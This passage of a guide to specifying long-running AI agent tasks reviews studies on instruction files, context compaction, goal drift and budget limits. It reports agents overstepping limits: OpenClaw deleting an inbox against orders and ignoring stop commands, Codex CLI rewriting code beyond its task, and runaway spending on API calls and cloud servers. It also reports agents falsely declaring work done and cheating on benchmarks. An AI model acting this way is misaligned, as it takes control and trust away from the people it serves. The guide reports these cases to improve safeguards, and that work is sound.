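| Agent | Extra sentence | Choices that followed the code | Runs that reported a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
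| Codex CLI | No | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 | 63 of 80 |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed when CLAUDE.md conflicted with the existing code, and almost always followed CLAUDE.md anyway. In the 79 runs where it reported a conflict, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. One reply listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were wrong. That reply helps a requester who reads it, but it comes after the agent has written the new code in the wrong style. All of these runs passed the tests, so a requester who checked only the test results would have missed the conflict.

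Codex CLI usually followed the instruction file without mentioning the conflict, and in 20 of its 80 runs it also rewrote existing code to match. In those 20 runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and the original tests failed after 17 of them. In one project, the instruction file called for plain text constants, so Codex CLI replaced an enumeration, a fixed list of named values that other code can import. The project's original tests relied on the enumeration and could no longer run.

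Outdated files are common enough for this to matter. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which nobody had edited 73.8% of the AI configuration files since first saving them. They also cite a survey of 356 public repositories, 23% of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Even busy projects fall behind. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its files still described the dashboard as a version 18 project and warned agents against using the newer patterns.

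### When existing code wins

In a second study from October 2026, *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues ran 5,625 trials in which agents added to existing software. The agents overwhelmingly copied the code already there, which appears at first to contradict the previous study.

Most of the trials used a small web service for managing tasks and projects. The agent had to add an endpoint (an address where other programs can request data) and could choose between two designs that worked equally well. For example, the endpoint could return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1". Both versions passed the hidden tests. The researchers studied six such pairs with four agents: Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI running GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

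The researchers first removed all the endpoints to see what agents do with nothing to copy. In 359 of 360 trials, the agents chose the same option from each pair, such as numbers for identifiers. The researchers then restored six endpoints, all written with the opposite options, and agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials.

The prompts in that second stage included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the choice. The result shows that agents can work out a convention from examples and apply it even when they strongly prefer another, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so without being asked.

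Location mattered more than the number of examples. Three of the six endpoints dealt with tasks, like the new one, and three dealt with projects. Agents adopted the less usual option in 347 of 360 trials (96%) when only the task endpoints used it, but in 13 of 360 (4%) when only the project endpoints did. In all 45 trials of Sonnet 4.6 where project files returned identifiers as text, the agent had those files in its context, and it explicitly discussed the difference in 22 of them, so the agents had not simply overlooked the project files.

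Even among the task files, the location of the examples mattered. Moving two examples to different files, with no other change, took GPT-6 Sol from adopting text identifiers in none of 15 trials to adopting them in all 15. In a test of field names, Sonnet 4.6 copied a single example in 11 of 15 trials when it was in the file that lists tasks, but two examples in the other task files had no effect. A team that has converted half its code to a new pattern can't rely on agents to continue that pattern.

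Finally, the researchers set all six endpoints against the option they wanted and tried different ways of asking for it. The table combines results for two of the pairs and two of the agents.

| Guidance in the task description | Trials that used the wanted option and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example of the wanted option | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that it takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
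| Both | 60 of 60 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the code example in all 30 trials. Sonnet 4.6 followed it in only eight of 30, presumably because the prompt did not specify whether the example took precedence over the six endpoints. For identifiers, the written rule specified text in the new endpoint and made its precedence explicit: "This instruction takes precedence over the ID representations used by existing handlers."

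In a separate comparison, the rule worked in all 60 trials when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the instruction file. It also worked in four open-source projects written in three programming languages, where putting a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 trials to 117 of 120.

### Why the two studies agree

In the trials where agents copied existing code, no written instruction specified the choice, and the prompt encouraged copying. When Zhu and colleagues wrote down a rule that contradicted the code, agents followed the rule, just as they followed the outdated files in Xu and Wu's experiment. The results suggest that agents give most weight to a written statement about the choice, then to code close to the work, then to code further away, and least to their own habits.

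The studies differ mainly in their criteria for success. Zhu and colleagues wanted the agent to follow the written rule because it expressed a new decision, while Xu and Wu wanted it to follow the code because the written rule was out of date.

| | Outdated file | Unfinished migration |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Use print | Return identifiers as text |
| Existing code | Uses logging | Returns identifiers as numbers |
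| How the conflict arose | The team changed the code and forgot the file | The team made a new decision and has not yet changed the code |
| Source to follow for new work | The code | The file |
| Effect of the rule "existing code wins" | The new code matches the project | The agent adds one more endpoint that the team will have to convert |

An agent that opens either project finds a file that specifies one thing and code that does another. The change history may help, but a recent edit to the file could have only corrected its spelling. Only someone who knows what the team decided can say for certain whether the file or the code is right.

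This is a serious limitation of a general rule such as the one Xu and Wu tested. They put the sentence in a file that applies to all of a user's projects, but the instruction file was the outdated source in every project they built. The rise from 4.2% to 91.4% shows how well the sentence works when the code is right. It doesn't show how often the sentence would hold back a migration, but agents obeyed it so closely that they would probably obey it during a migration too.

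Teams therefore have to specify which source takes precedence on each matter. A team in the middle of a migration could write: "For log messages, follow the existing modules. For identifiers in new endpoints, return text, as we decided on 1 September. This takes precedence over the existing endpoints, which you should leave as they are." The last instruction is there to prevent rewrites like Codex CLI's, since a decision about new work does not automatically authorise the agent to change old work.

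Finance has the same problem. If the manual counts invoices and last quarter's report counted payments, the manual may be years out of date, or the company may have just changed its definition.

### Does the trained ranking explain the result?

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to the instruction hierarchy. The harness gives the model the instruction file in a user message, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. In Claude Code, the message introduces the file with the warning "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI adds no such warning and followed the file slightly more often, so the warning is not essential to this behaviour.

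Xu and Wu derived two predictions from their hierarchy explanation. Agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and an instruction giving the code precedence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions came true, but other explanations lead to the same predictions. Agents may favour the file because it states a convention explicitly, while the code only illustrates one. They may also reasonably assume that the file reflects the team's current intention and that the code hasn't been updated yet, which would fit Claude Code's complaint about modules that went against the file. Under any of these explanations, an obedient agent would follow a new instruction that addressed the conflict directly. Xu and Wu themselves call the result only "consistent with" their explanation.

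A better test would change only how the agent receives the outdated lines, by putting them in an ordinary document that it opens itself. They would then arrive as tool output, like the code. If agents still followed them nine times out of ten, the explanation would be wrong, or at least not the main one.

Some existing results suggest that rank is not the only influence. Sonnet 4.6 mostly disregarded the code example in the user's request and copied the endpoints instead, although the request ranked higher. This does not refute the explanation, because an example is not quite an order. Claude Code also followed the outdated file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money and configuration settings, although the file's lines on those topics had the same rank as the rest of the file.

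The experiments tested the remedy directly, so a requester can use it without waiting for the explanation. The explanation matters more to developers deciding what to change. If delivery is the cause, they could change how the harness presents the file. If agents are guessing at the team's intention, developers would do better to record when and why each line was written.

### Whether instruction files help at all

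Agents follow instruction files closely, but the files don't necessarily help them finish more tasks. The ETH Zurich study mentioned earlier, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar ones, whose developers had written instruction files.

| Instruction file, compared with none | Average change in success rate | Average change in cost |
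|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model, less familiar projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, less familiar projects | +2.4% | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. If the developers' files made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time. The extra cost was more certain. The paper describes 19% as the most that developers' files added to the cost, but according to its cost figures, 19% is the average. For GPT-5.2, the cost of a task rose 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54. Developers' files did better than model-written ones, however.

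The agents did act on the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the expense. The project overview, which many of the files included, helped least. Agents with an overview took just as long to reach the code that needed changing.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared three ways of giving agents guidance, using 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted 15 of the tasks, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, attempted all 17.

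| Guidance | Claude Code's success rate | Codex's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole instruction file, always in context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| A set of pages to consult when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small enough to be chance, but with so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. The failures are stronger evidence that the agents lacked skill rather than guidance. In one, the agent had to renew a login before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. Nothing in the project's guidance would have corrected that. Rerunning two of the closest failures with the real instruction files never produced a pass.

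Guidance did seem to help in one narrow way. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The result comes from a handful of tasks in a single project, and Khatri noticed the pattern only after the fact. But it is plausible, because the agent had no quick way to find out how slow the tests were.

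These disappointing results are compatible with the rule that succeeded in 117 of 120 trials, because the studies measured different things. Khatri, like Gloaguen and colleagues, counted a task as successful if the program passed its tests. Zhu and colleagues also required the agent to choose the option that the team wanted, which the tests could not detect. The model can at least learn about such a decision from an instruction file. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave agents unusually detailed task descriptions for the less familiar projects, which left less for a file to add.

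Any line in an instruction file can go out of date. A project overview costs money, brings little benefit and becomes misleading as soon as someone moves a folder. It is better to limit the file to conventions, costs and precedence rules that an agent could not find in the code. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* similarly recommends that developers who use its newer models revisit instruction files and task prompts "to avoid bloated context".

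### A precedence table for the quarterly report

Both October studies concerned coding conventions, and neither tested a policy, a database or an email. It is still reasonable to infer that written precedence works as well for office documents, because there too the agent has several plausible sources and nothing in them shows which one the requester would believe.

For the quarterly report, the requester could write the following table. Each row covers one question, because a source can rank first on one question and have no authority on another.

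| Matter | Source to believe | Owner | Version | Scope | If another source disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as revenue | Revenue policy | Finance director | Version 4, in force from 1 April 2026 | Sales from that date onwards | Apply the policy and list the documents that use another definition |
| Amounts and dates of invoices | Ledger database | Head of accounting | Copy taken on 6 July 2026, after the June accounts closed | All regions; no authority on definitions | Use the ledger and list any difference above $1,000 |
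| Whether to include the branch that closed in May | Email with the subject "Northern branch" | Finance director | Sent on 30 June 2026 | This report only | Follow the email and give the branch's sales in a note |
| Anything else | None | – | – | – | Give both versions with their sources, and do not choose between them |

The owner can correct the source, so the agent's list of conflicts can go to that person. The version matters because the agent may find an older copy of the policy in another folder. The last row keeps the agent from guessing when the table doesn't cover a conflict. That row could also require the agent to ask a person to settle the conflict, depending on the rules for asking.

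With this table, the agent can choose among the three figures from the start of the section. Revenue under the policy is the total of invoices, which the ledger lists as $4.2 million, so that is the revenue for the quarter. The agent adds the dashboard's $3.9 million and the email's $4.5 million to the list of conflicts, noting that the dashboard counts payments and the email includes an order without an invoice. The requester can then ask the owner of the dashboard to change its label.

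Some conflicts are less obvious. Suppose the ledger's "revenue" column still adds up payments, as the previous version of the policy required. An agent told only that "the ledger is authoritative" might copy $3.9 million from that column. The table gives the ledger no authority over definitions, so an agent following the table should add up the invoices itself.

Suppose also that the finance director announces on 3 July that the company will count revenue on delivery from the third quarter. This is the newest document and comes from the right person, but it doesn't apply to April, May or June. A rule such as "the latest document wins" would therefore produce the wrong report. The agent should instead use the policy that was in force during the period it is reporting on. The comparison with the previous quarter raises the same issue, because that quarter ended before version 4 took effect.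 If that quarter's published figure counted payments, the requester should specify whether the agent should recalculate it from invoices or state that the two quarters use different definitions.

The email about the closed branch would normally have no authority over the agent, because it arrives as tool output. It has authority here only because the requester's table names it, much as the sentence in Xu and Wu's experiment gave precedence to code. The table should name a single message by subject and date. A broader rule, such as "follow emails from the finance director", would give the same authority to anyone who could forge the director's name, undoing the instruction hierarchy's protection. Copying the decision into the task specification is safer still, with the email kept as a record of who made it.

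The top-ranked source can also be wrong. If someone typed $420,000 into the ledger for an invoice of $42,000, an agent following the rule would still use the ledger. But if the agent could decide entry by entry when to override the ledger, nobody could reproduce its total. The requester can limit the damage by setting a threshold above which a disagreement stops the work. For example, the agent could finish the report despite a difference of $2,000 but hold back a region's figures if the ledger and the signed invoices differ by more than 1% of that region's sales.

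The list of conflicts should be a required part of the result. Codex CLI reported a disagreement in only two of 80 runs when nobody asked it to, and in all 80 when the instructions required it. The list also shows the owners which documents to correct, so the next agent finds fewer conflicts.

A precedence table can go out of date, and agents will probably follow it just as closely when it does. It needs a date and an owner, and someone should check it before each new quarter. The requester can also test it easily during a trial run by changing one region's total in a copy of the dashboard. The agent should then report the ledger's figure and list the difference. If it reports the altered total or lists no conflicts, the requester has found a fault before the board sees any figures.

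## Keeping the specification in force over hours and days

An agent can apply a precedence table only while the table is in its context. On a job that takes two days, the harness may replace the original request with a summary, and later replace that summary with another. Either replacement can drop a line such as "change nothing in the ledger" without alerting the requester.

### An inbox too large for its instructions

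In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on a user's accounts, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the request ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting messages. Yue twice told it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

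Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to fill the context window and trigger compaction, and Yue believes the agent lost the instruction to wait at that point. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives this cause only as Yue's account. A small test could not have exposed such a fault, because a small inbox doesn't trigger compaction. A trial run on one region of the quarterly report would not expose it either, for the same reason.

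*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a short message telling it to continue, which did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted email in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (about 37%).

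When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Repeating an instruction helps, but an agent that must not delete email should not have a tool for deleting it.

### Which instructions compaction drops

Wang and colleagues call a rule like Yue's a side constraint, meaning that removing it changes which actions are acceptable but not the goal of the task. They inserted 15 such constraints into long histories of chat, tool use and research, and found that summaries of those histories kept 17% of the constraints on average. The models were mostly small, and many of the histories were assembled from separate conversations, which probably made a single constraint easier to miss. But even when the constraints came from real software issues written by people, no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them.

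*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on tasks that last for hours. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. The harness prompted for summaries that kept any constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary is based on the one before, so a rule omitted from one can't return in the next.

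GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the rise over time may come from the mix of models, if the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions where people had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The resulting summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent can also recover a feature missing from the summary by looking at its own files. If the summary for the quarterly report omits the chart of regional sales, the half-finished chart is still in the folder, but nothing there shows that the requester ruled out a forecast.

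For the same reason, a good result is poor evidence that the agent kept its instructions. More frequent compaction barely changed the benchmark scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although both models were losing rules. The study does not show that the losses caused cheating, because the agents that cheated began cheating before the first compaction.

Emphasising constraints helps only modestly. Wang and colleagues found that adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share of constraints that gpt-oss-120b kept from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summarising prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another, so most were still lost.

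Keeping the constraints separate from the summary worked much better. The researchers had a small model read each user message, copy any constraint into a list, and attach the list to every compacted context. The list retained over 90% of the constraints. On questions with one compliant and one non-compliant answer, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%. A requester can write such a list by hand and have the harness insert it after each compaction.

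A complete archive of each session is of limited use because an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to look for it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps such an archive outside the context window, so the harness can retrieve anything a summary omitted. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, no model's score improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not measure whether agents used the file to recover lost rules.

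### When the work so far replaces the objective

An agent can also have the objective in its context and gradually stop pursuing it, which researchers call goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent had to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour companies with low emissions. Drift at each step was

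drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total budget

A drift score of 0 means the agent is following the goal completely, and 1 means it has abandoned the goal. An agent with $70 of a $100 budget in profitable stocks and $30 in the others has a drift score of 0.3.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, each setting had only ten runs, and an experiment in a simulated emergency room produced a different pattern. Still, if a cheap model starts a job and a stronger one finishes it, the stronger model may treat the earlier mistakes as the way to do the job.

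In another experiment, the instructions made low emissions a temporary goal and told the agent to return to pursuing profit once it passed a threshold. The newer models generally identified when to switch. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after a long first phase, most put new money into profitable stocks without selling the low-emission stocks they already held, even though the instructions covered the whole budget. Similarly, an agent that corrects its definition of revenue halfway through the quarterly report might use the new definition in later tables but leave the earlier ones unchanged.

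Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a simpler failure. Late in a software project, an agent starting a new session would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. It judged completion by the features that already worked instead of by the original request. In other sessions, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what it had been doing.

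### A fixed specification, a changeable plan and a log

In an experiment at OpenAI described in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) gave Codex an empty project folder and asked it to build a design tool. Choi put the instructions in files that the agent could reread throughout the run.

| File | Contents | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt.md | Goals, non-goals, hard constraints, deliverables and the checks for "done" | Building something impressive that nobody asked for |
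| Plan.md | Small milestones, each with acceptance criteria and test commands, and notes on decisions | Building on failed work, or reopening settled questions |
| Implement.md | Working rules: follow the plan, test after each milestone, fix failures before continuing | Letting the task grow |
| Documentation.md | Current status, decisions and reasons, how to run the program, known faults | Leaving a person or a later session to guess what happened |

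Separating the specification from the plan lets the agent revise its approach without revising its objective. Choi's working rules weaken this separation by calling the plan the "source of truth". That is reasonable for choosing the next step, but if the plan for the quarterly report omits the note on the closed branch, the agent can complete every milestone and still leave the note out. The agent avoids this if it also has a rule to follow the specification and correct the plan wherever the two disagree.

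The specification also needs protection from the agent, which could relax a criterion it finds hard to meet. In the solver project, the main instructions were in CLAUDE.md, and Mishra-Sharma sees an advantage in letting the agent edit that file as it learns. It is safer, though, to put the objective, criteria and constraints in a read-only file and let the agent record what it learns in the log.

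The solver's log, CHANGELOG.md, was for recording progress, accuracy at key points, known limitations and failed approaches. One sample entry records that a method for solving the equations did not work and names its replacement. Without such entries, later sessions would try the failed approaches again. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier account of the project, advises telling each new session what to read in the log before it writes any code.

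A new session should read the specification before the log, and rerun the checks instead of trusting a note that they passed, because the agent wrote the log and may have recorded a misunderstanding as fact. The agent should also reread the specification after each compaction, before each milestone and before it reports completion. Reading a thousand-word specification 50 times would add only about 85,000 tokens to a run, compared with the about 13 million that Codex used on the design tool.

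### A list that starts with every item failing

To stop later sessions from declaring the work finished too early, Anthropic had the first session expand a short request into a list of more than 200 features. One entry, for a button that starts a new chat, included steps for testing it. Every feature was initially marked as failing, and later sessions worked through them one at a time, so each session could see which features remained. ZenML, a software company that summarised the experiment, reports that the list was in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries there than in ordinary formatted text.

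The marks are only as reliable as the tests behind them. If the session that wrote the list misread the request, the list will also be wrong, so the requester should read it before the work continues.

Feature lists usually describe things to build, but compaction tends to lose prohibitions. A requester can add prohibitions to the list as well, with entries such as "the ledger is identical to the copy taken on 6 July". The agent has to test these entries again at the end, because a later action can break one that passed earlier.

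### Stored goals and the restart loop

Codex stores the text of a Goal in the session's saved state, outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that when a turn ends, Codex can start another if the Goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending and the user has not sent a new message. If an automatic turn makes no tool calls, Codex doesn't start the next one, which prevents it from continuing without making progress. The model can mark a Goal complete when the evidence supports that, but only the user or the system can pause or clear it.

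*Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes /goal as OpenAI's version of the "Ralph loop", a program that sends an agent back to work whenever it stops. Codex does this mainly by inserting a prepared prompt at the end of a turn. Anthropic used a simpler loop on the solver because agents sometimes stopped partway through a long task and gave an excuse, such as that it was getting late. The loop asked the agent whether it was really done, and the agent often answered that it wasn't.

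The sample message that the loop repeats for the solver restated the target of 0.1% accuracy across the entire parameter range. This keeps the objective in view, but the message contains none of the project's prohibitions, so the agent depended on CLAUDE.md for those. For the quarterly report, it would be better to repeat an instruction to reread the specification, test each criterion and constraint, and continue if any test fails.

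A loop can also start a new session on each pass. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used a loop that gave every new session the same file of instructions, so each session began with the original wording rather than a summary. The loop was set to run indefinitely, but one agent accidentally stopped it by shutting down the program running it.

A loop can keep an agent working but can't measure the quality of the work. The solver's loop stopped when the agent replied "DONE", so a mistaken "DONE" could still end it early.

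### What the three published runs prove

| Run | Scale | What the specification required | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool, GPT-5.3-Codex | About 25 hours, 13 million tokens, 30,000 lines of code | A list of deliverables, with checks and a demonstration | A working editor with live collaboration, comments and export, but not ready for production |
| Cosmology solver, Claude Opus 4.6 | A few days, with several restarts | Agreement with the CLASS solver to within 0.1% | Agreement to better than 1%, but not acceptable in every regime |
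| C compiler, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, just under $20,000, 100,000 lines of code | A new optimising compiler, with no dependencies, that can compile Linux | Compiles Linux for three types of processor, but relies on an existing compiler for one stage |

The design tool shows that an agent can work unattended for a full day and produce software that someone can try. Salle and colleagues found that the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries, so the files plausibly kept Choi's run on course. But the two studies used different harnesses and tasks, and Choi did not repeat the project without the files. Choi also did not report whether the agent obeyed every constraint.

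The solver had an external numerical standard, so readers can see that the agent fell short of it, which makes the report more informative than a general claim of success. The agent missed the target despite having a clear criterion and a restart loop, so the method does not guarantee success.

The compiler provides the strongest evidence, because its source code is public and anyone can test it. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini specified the result and a few design decisions but put most of the effort into tests, reasoning that an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from saving changes that broke working code.

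The compiler still did not meet parts of its specification. On some machines it relied on the existing compiler GCC for one stage of starting Linux, because its own output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. The programs it compiled also ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations but did not fully succeed, which suggests that the cause was the model's limited ability rather than a forgotten instruction.

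OpenAI and Anthropic chose these projects, ran them on their own models and decided what to publish. The runs therefore show what was possible in early 2026, but not how often similar attempts would succeed. Carlini's report is less selective than it could have been, since it mentions that earlier Claude models failed at the same project. Current models are stronger, so an agent today would not necessarily fail in the same ways these runs did.

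### A remedy that outlived its problem

Some models wrap up a task early when they estimate that their context window is nearly full. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and saw it clearly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that does this might write a brief conclusion to the quarterly report before it has analysed the last two regions.

Compaction did not solve the problem, because the same agent continued from the shortened history and could still act as if it were running out of room. Anthropic instead used context resets, in which the harness clears the window, starts a fresh agent and gives it a written account of the work so far and the next steps. Resets take extra time and tokens, and anything left out of the handover is lost to the new agent.

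When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent no longer finished early, and Anthropic says the resets had become "dead weight". It removed them and let the agent work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic doesn't publish figures for how often either model finished early, but it has little reason to exaggerate, because it was reporting that its own remedy had become unnecessary.

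Every rule in a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do, and that assumption may be false for a new model. Anthropic recommends reviewing the rules whenever a new model arrives. When Anthropic first tried to simplify a harness, it removed too much at once and couldn't tell which parts had mattered when performance fell. It then removed one part at a time and compared the results.

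The same applies to instructions that a requester writes to work around a weakness, such as "start a new session after each region". If the requester notes the model and the problem beside such a line, the next person will know when to test whether it is still needed. The objective and the constraints remain necessary, because even a stronger model can't know that the finance director wants the closed branch included.

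### Changing the specification during a run

Suppose that on 8 July, with the quarterly report half finished, the finance director decides that the board should see sales by product line instead of by region. If the requester only edits the specification file, the agent may not notice. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues reversed the fund's goal after 15 steps by altering the original system message, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. A requester should therefore edit the file and send the agent a message about the change.

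That message should distinguish what has changed from what has not. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents on projects that change while they work. An agent given a new goal must follow it and also preserve every earlier requirement still in force. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system that starts a new task contract when a message materially changes the objective, the deliverables or their acceptance criteria, and carries over only the work that remains valid. A question about progress does not change the contract.

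| Part of the amendment | For the quarterly report |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 2, 8 July 2026; replaces version 1 |
| Superseded | "Report sales by region" becomes "report sales by product line" |
| Still in force | The precedence table, read-only access to the ledger, no forecast |
| Work to keep | The April–June invoices already copied from the ledger |
| Work to redo | Every regional table and chart, and any commentary that relies on them |
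| Checks to repeat | All of them, with product totals in place of regional totals |

The last row is easy to forget. The script may have confirmed that morning that every regional total matched the ledger, but that check didn't cover the new tables. *SWE-Shift* treats results that refer to an earlier state as a separate hazard. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) applies the same final acceptance checks whether the agent received its requirements all at once or in stages, which is a sensible rule for real work too.

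Work done for a requirement can keep influencing an agent after that requirement is dropped. *GitHarness* (2026) deals with this by saving versions of the requirements with the work and returning to an earlier state that is compatible with the new requirements. A requester can do something similar if the agent saves a version after each meaningful piece of work, as Anthropic advised for the solver. For the quarterly report, the agent would return to the version with the complete set of invoices and no regional tables, instead of rewriting a regional report line by line.

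Codex users can change a running task by pausing the goal, editing it and resuming, or by sending a follow-up message that adjusts a constraint, according to OpenAI. Compaction may later drop the message because it is part of the conversation, so a lasting change belongs in the text of the goal or in the specification file. For the solver, Anthropic suggested that the harness periodically check a file called STEERING.md for new instructions and insert them into the agent's context. Anyone who can edit such a file can redirect the agent, so the file needs the same protection as the specification.

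Before the run resumes, the requester can ask the agent to list the requirements now in force, and can then compare that list with version 2. If the list still includes regional tables or omits the ban on a forecast, the requester can correct the agent.

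## Setting limits on tokens, money and time

An agent can keep its instructions in view throughout a run and still spend far more than the result is worth. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an agent assigned to reconcile anomalies in a financial company's accounting ledger. Its formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data). The agent kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. No attacker was involved. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. Pogorelec (2026) also covered the case for Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

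Each call cost about $3.30 on average, so a $20 limit enforced by software as the charges arose would have stopped the agent after about six calls.

### What each limit catches

| Limit on | Misuse it catches | What can slip past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Reading and reasoning far beyond what the job needs | Paid services, or a needlessly expensive model |
| Money | Any mixture of costs on the bill it covers | Charges on another company's bill |
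| Elapsed time | Waiting on a program that has hung, or finishing after the deadline | A fast loop, such as the ledger agent's |
| Tool calls | Retrying the same failed action | A few very expensive calls |
| Rounds of revision | An agent and a grader passing work back and forth over small faults | One round that never ends |
| Resources in the world | Renting servers, placing orders or sending messages on a large scale | Overspending on the model itself |

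Microsoft describes an agent that gets a weak result from a tool and keeps retrying until a few hundred model calls have cost more than the task was worth. These retries are easy to miss because each one is cheap and none looks wrong on its own. A limit on calls stops this kind of run early. Docker's agent software lets a requester set separate limits on cost, tokens and working time for the same run, which stops when it reaches any of them. A limit on working time does not set a deadline, so if the quarterly report must reach the board by noon on Friday, the specification has to include that time as well.

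Resources that an agent can buy, such as cloud servers, need a spending limit separate from the one on model usage. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent with full access to an account at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. It had to scan a hobbyists' computer network by a deadline. It rented five large servers and other equipment, then ran the same set-up instructions repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network's community estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

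Ordering servers takes very few tokens, so a token limit would probably not have stopped this agent. An AWS budget alert would have come late, because the billing data behind it can lag by up to 24 hours. InfoQ recommends account rules that forbid large servers, along with alerts that go out when an agent creates a server rather than when the charge appears. For the quarterly report, the simplest limit is to give the agent no means of buying anything.

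### Advisory and enforced budgets

An advisory budget is a limit the agent knows about and should plan around, but nothing enforces it. With an enforced budget, software stops or pauses the run at the limit, whatever the agent does. A run usually needs both. An agent that knows its budget can leave time to finish a table and write up its results, but an agent stuck in a loop may ignore the budget. An enforced limit stops the loop, but it can cut off a well-behaved agent halfway through a table if the agent didn't know the limit was near.

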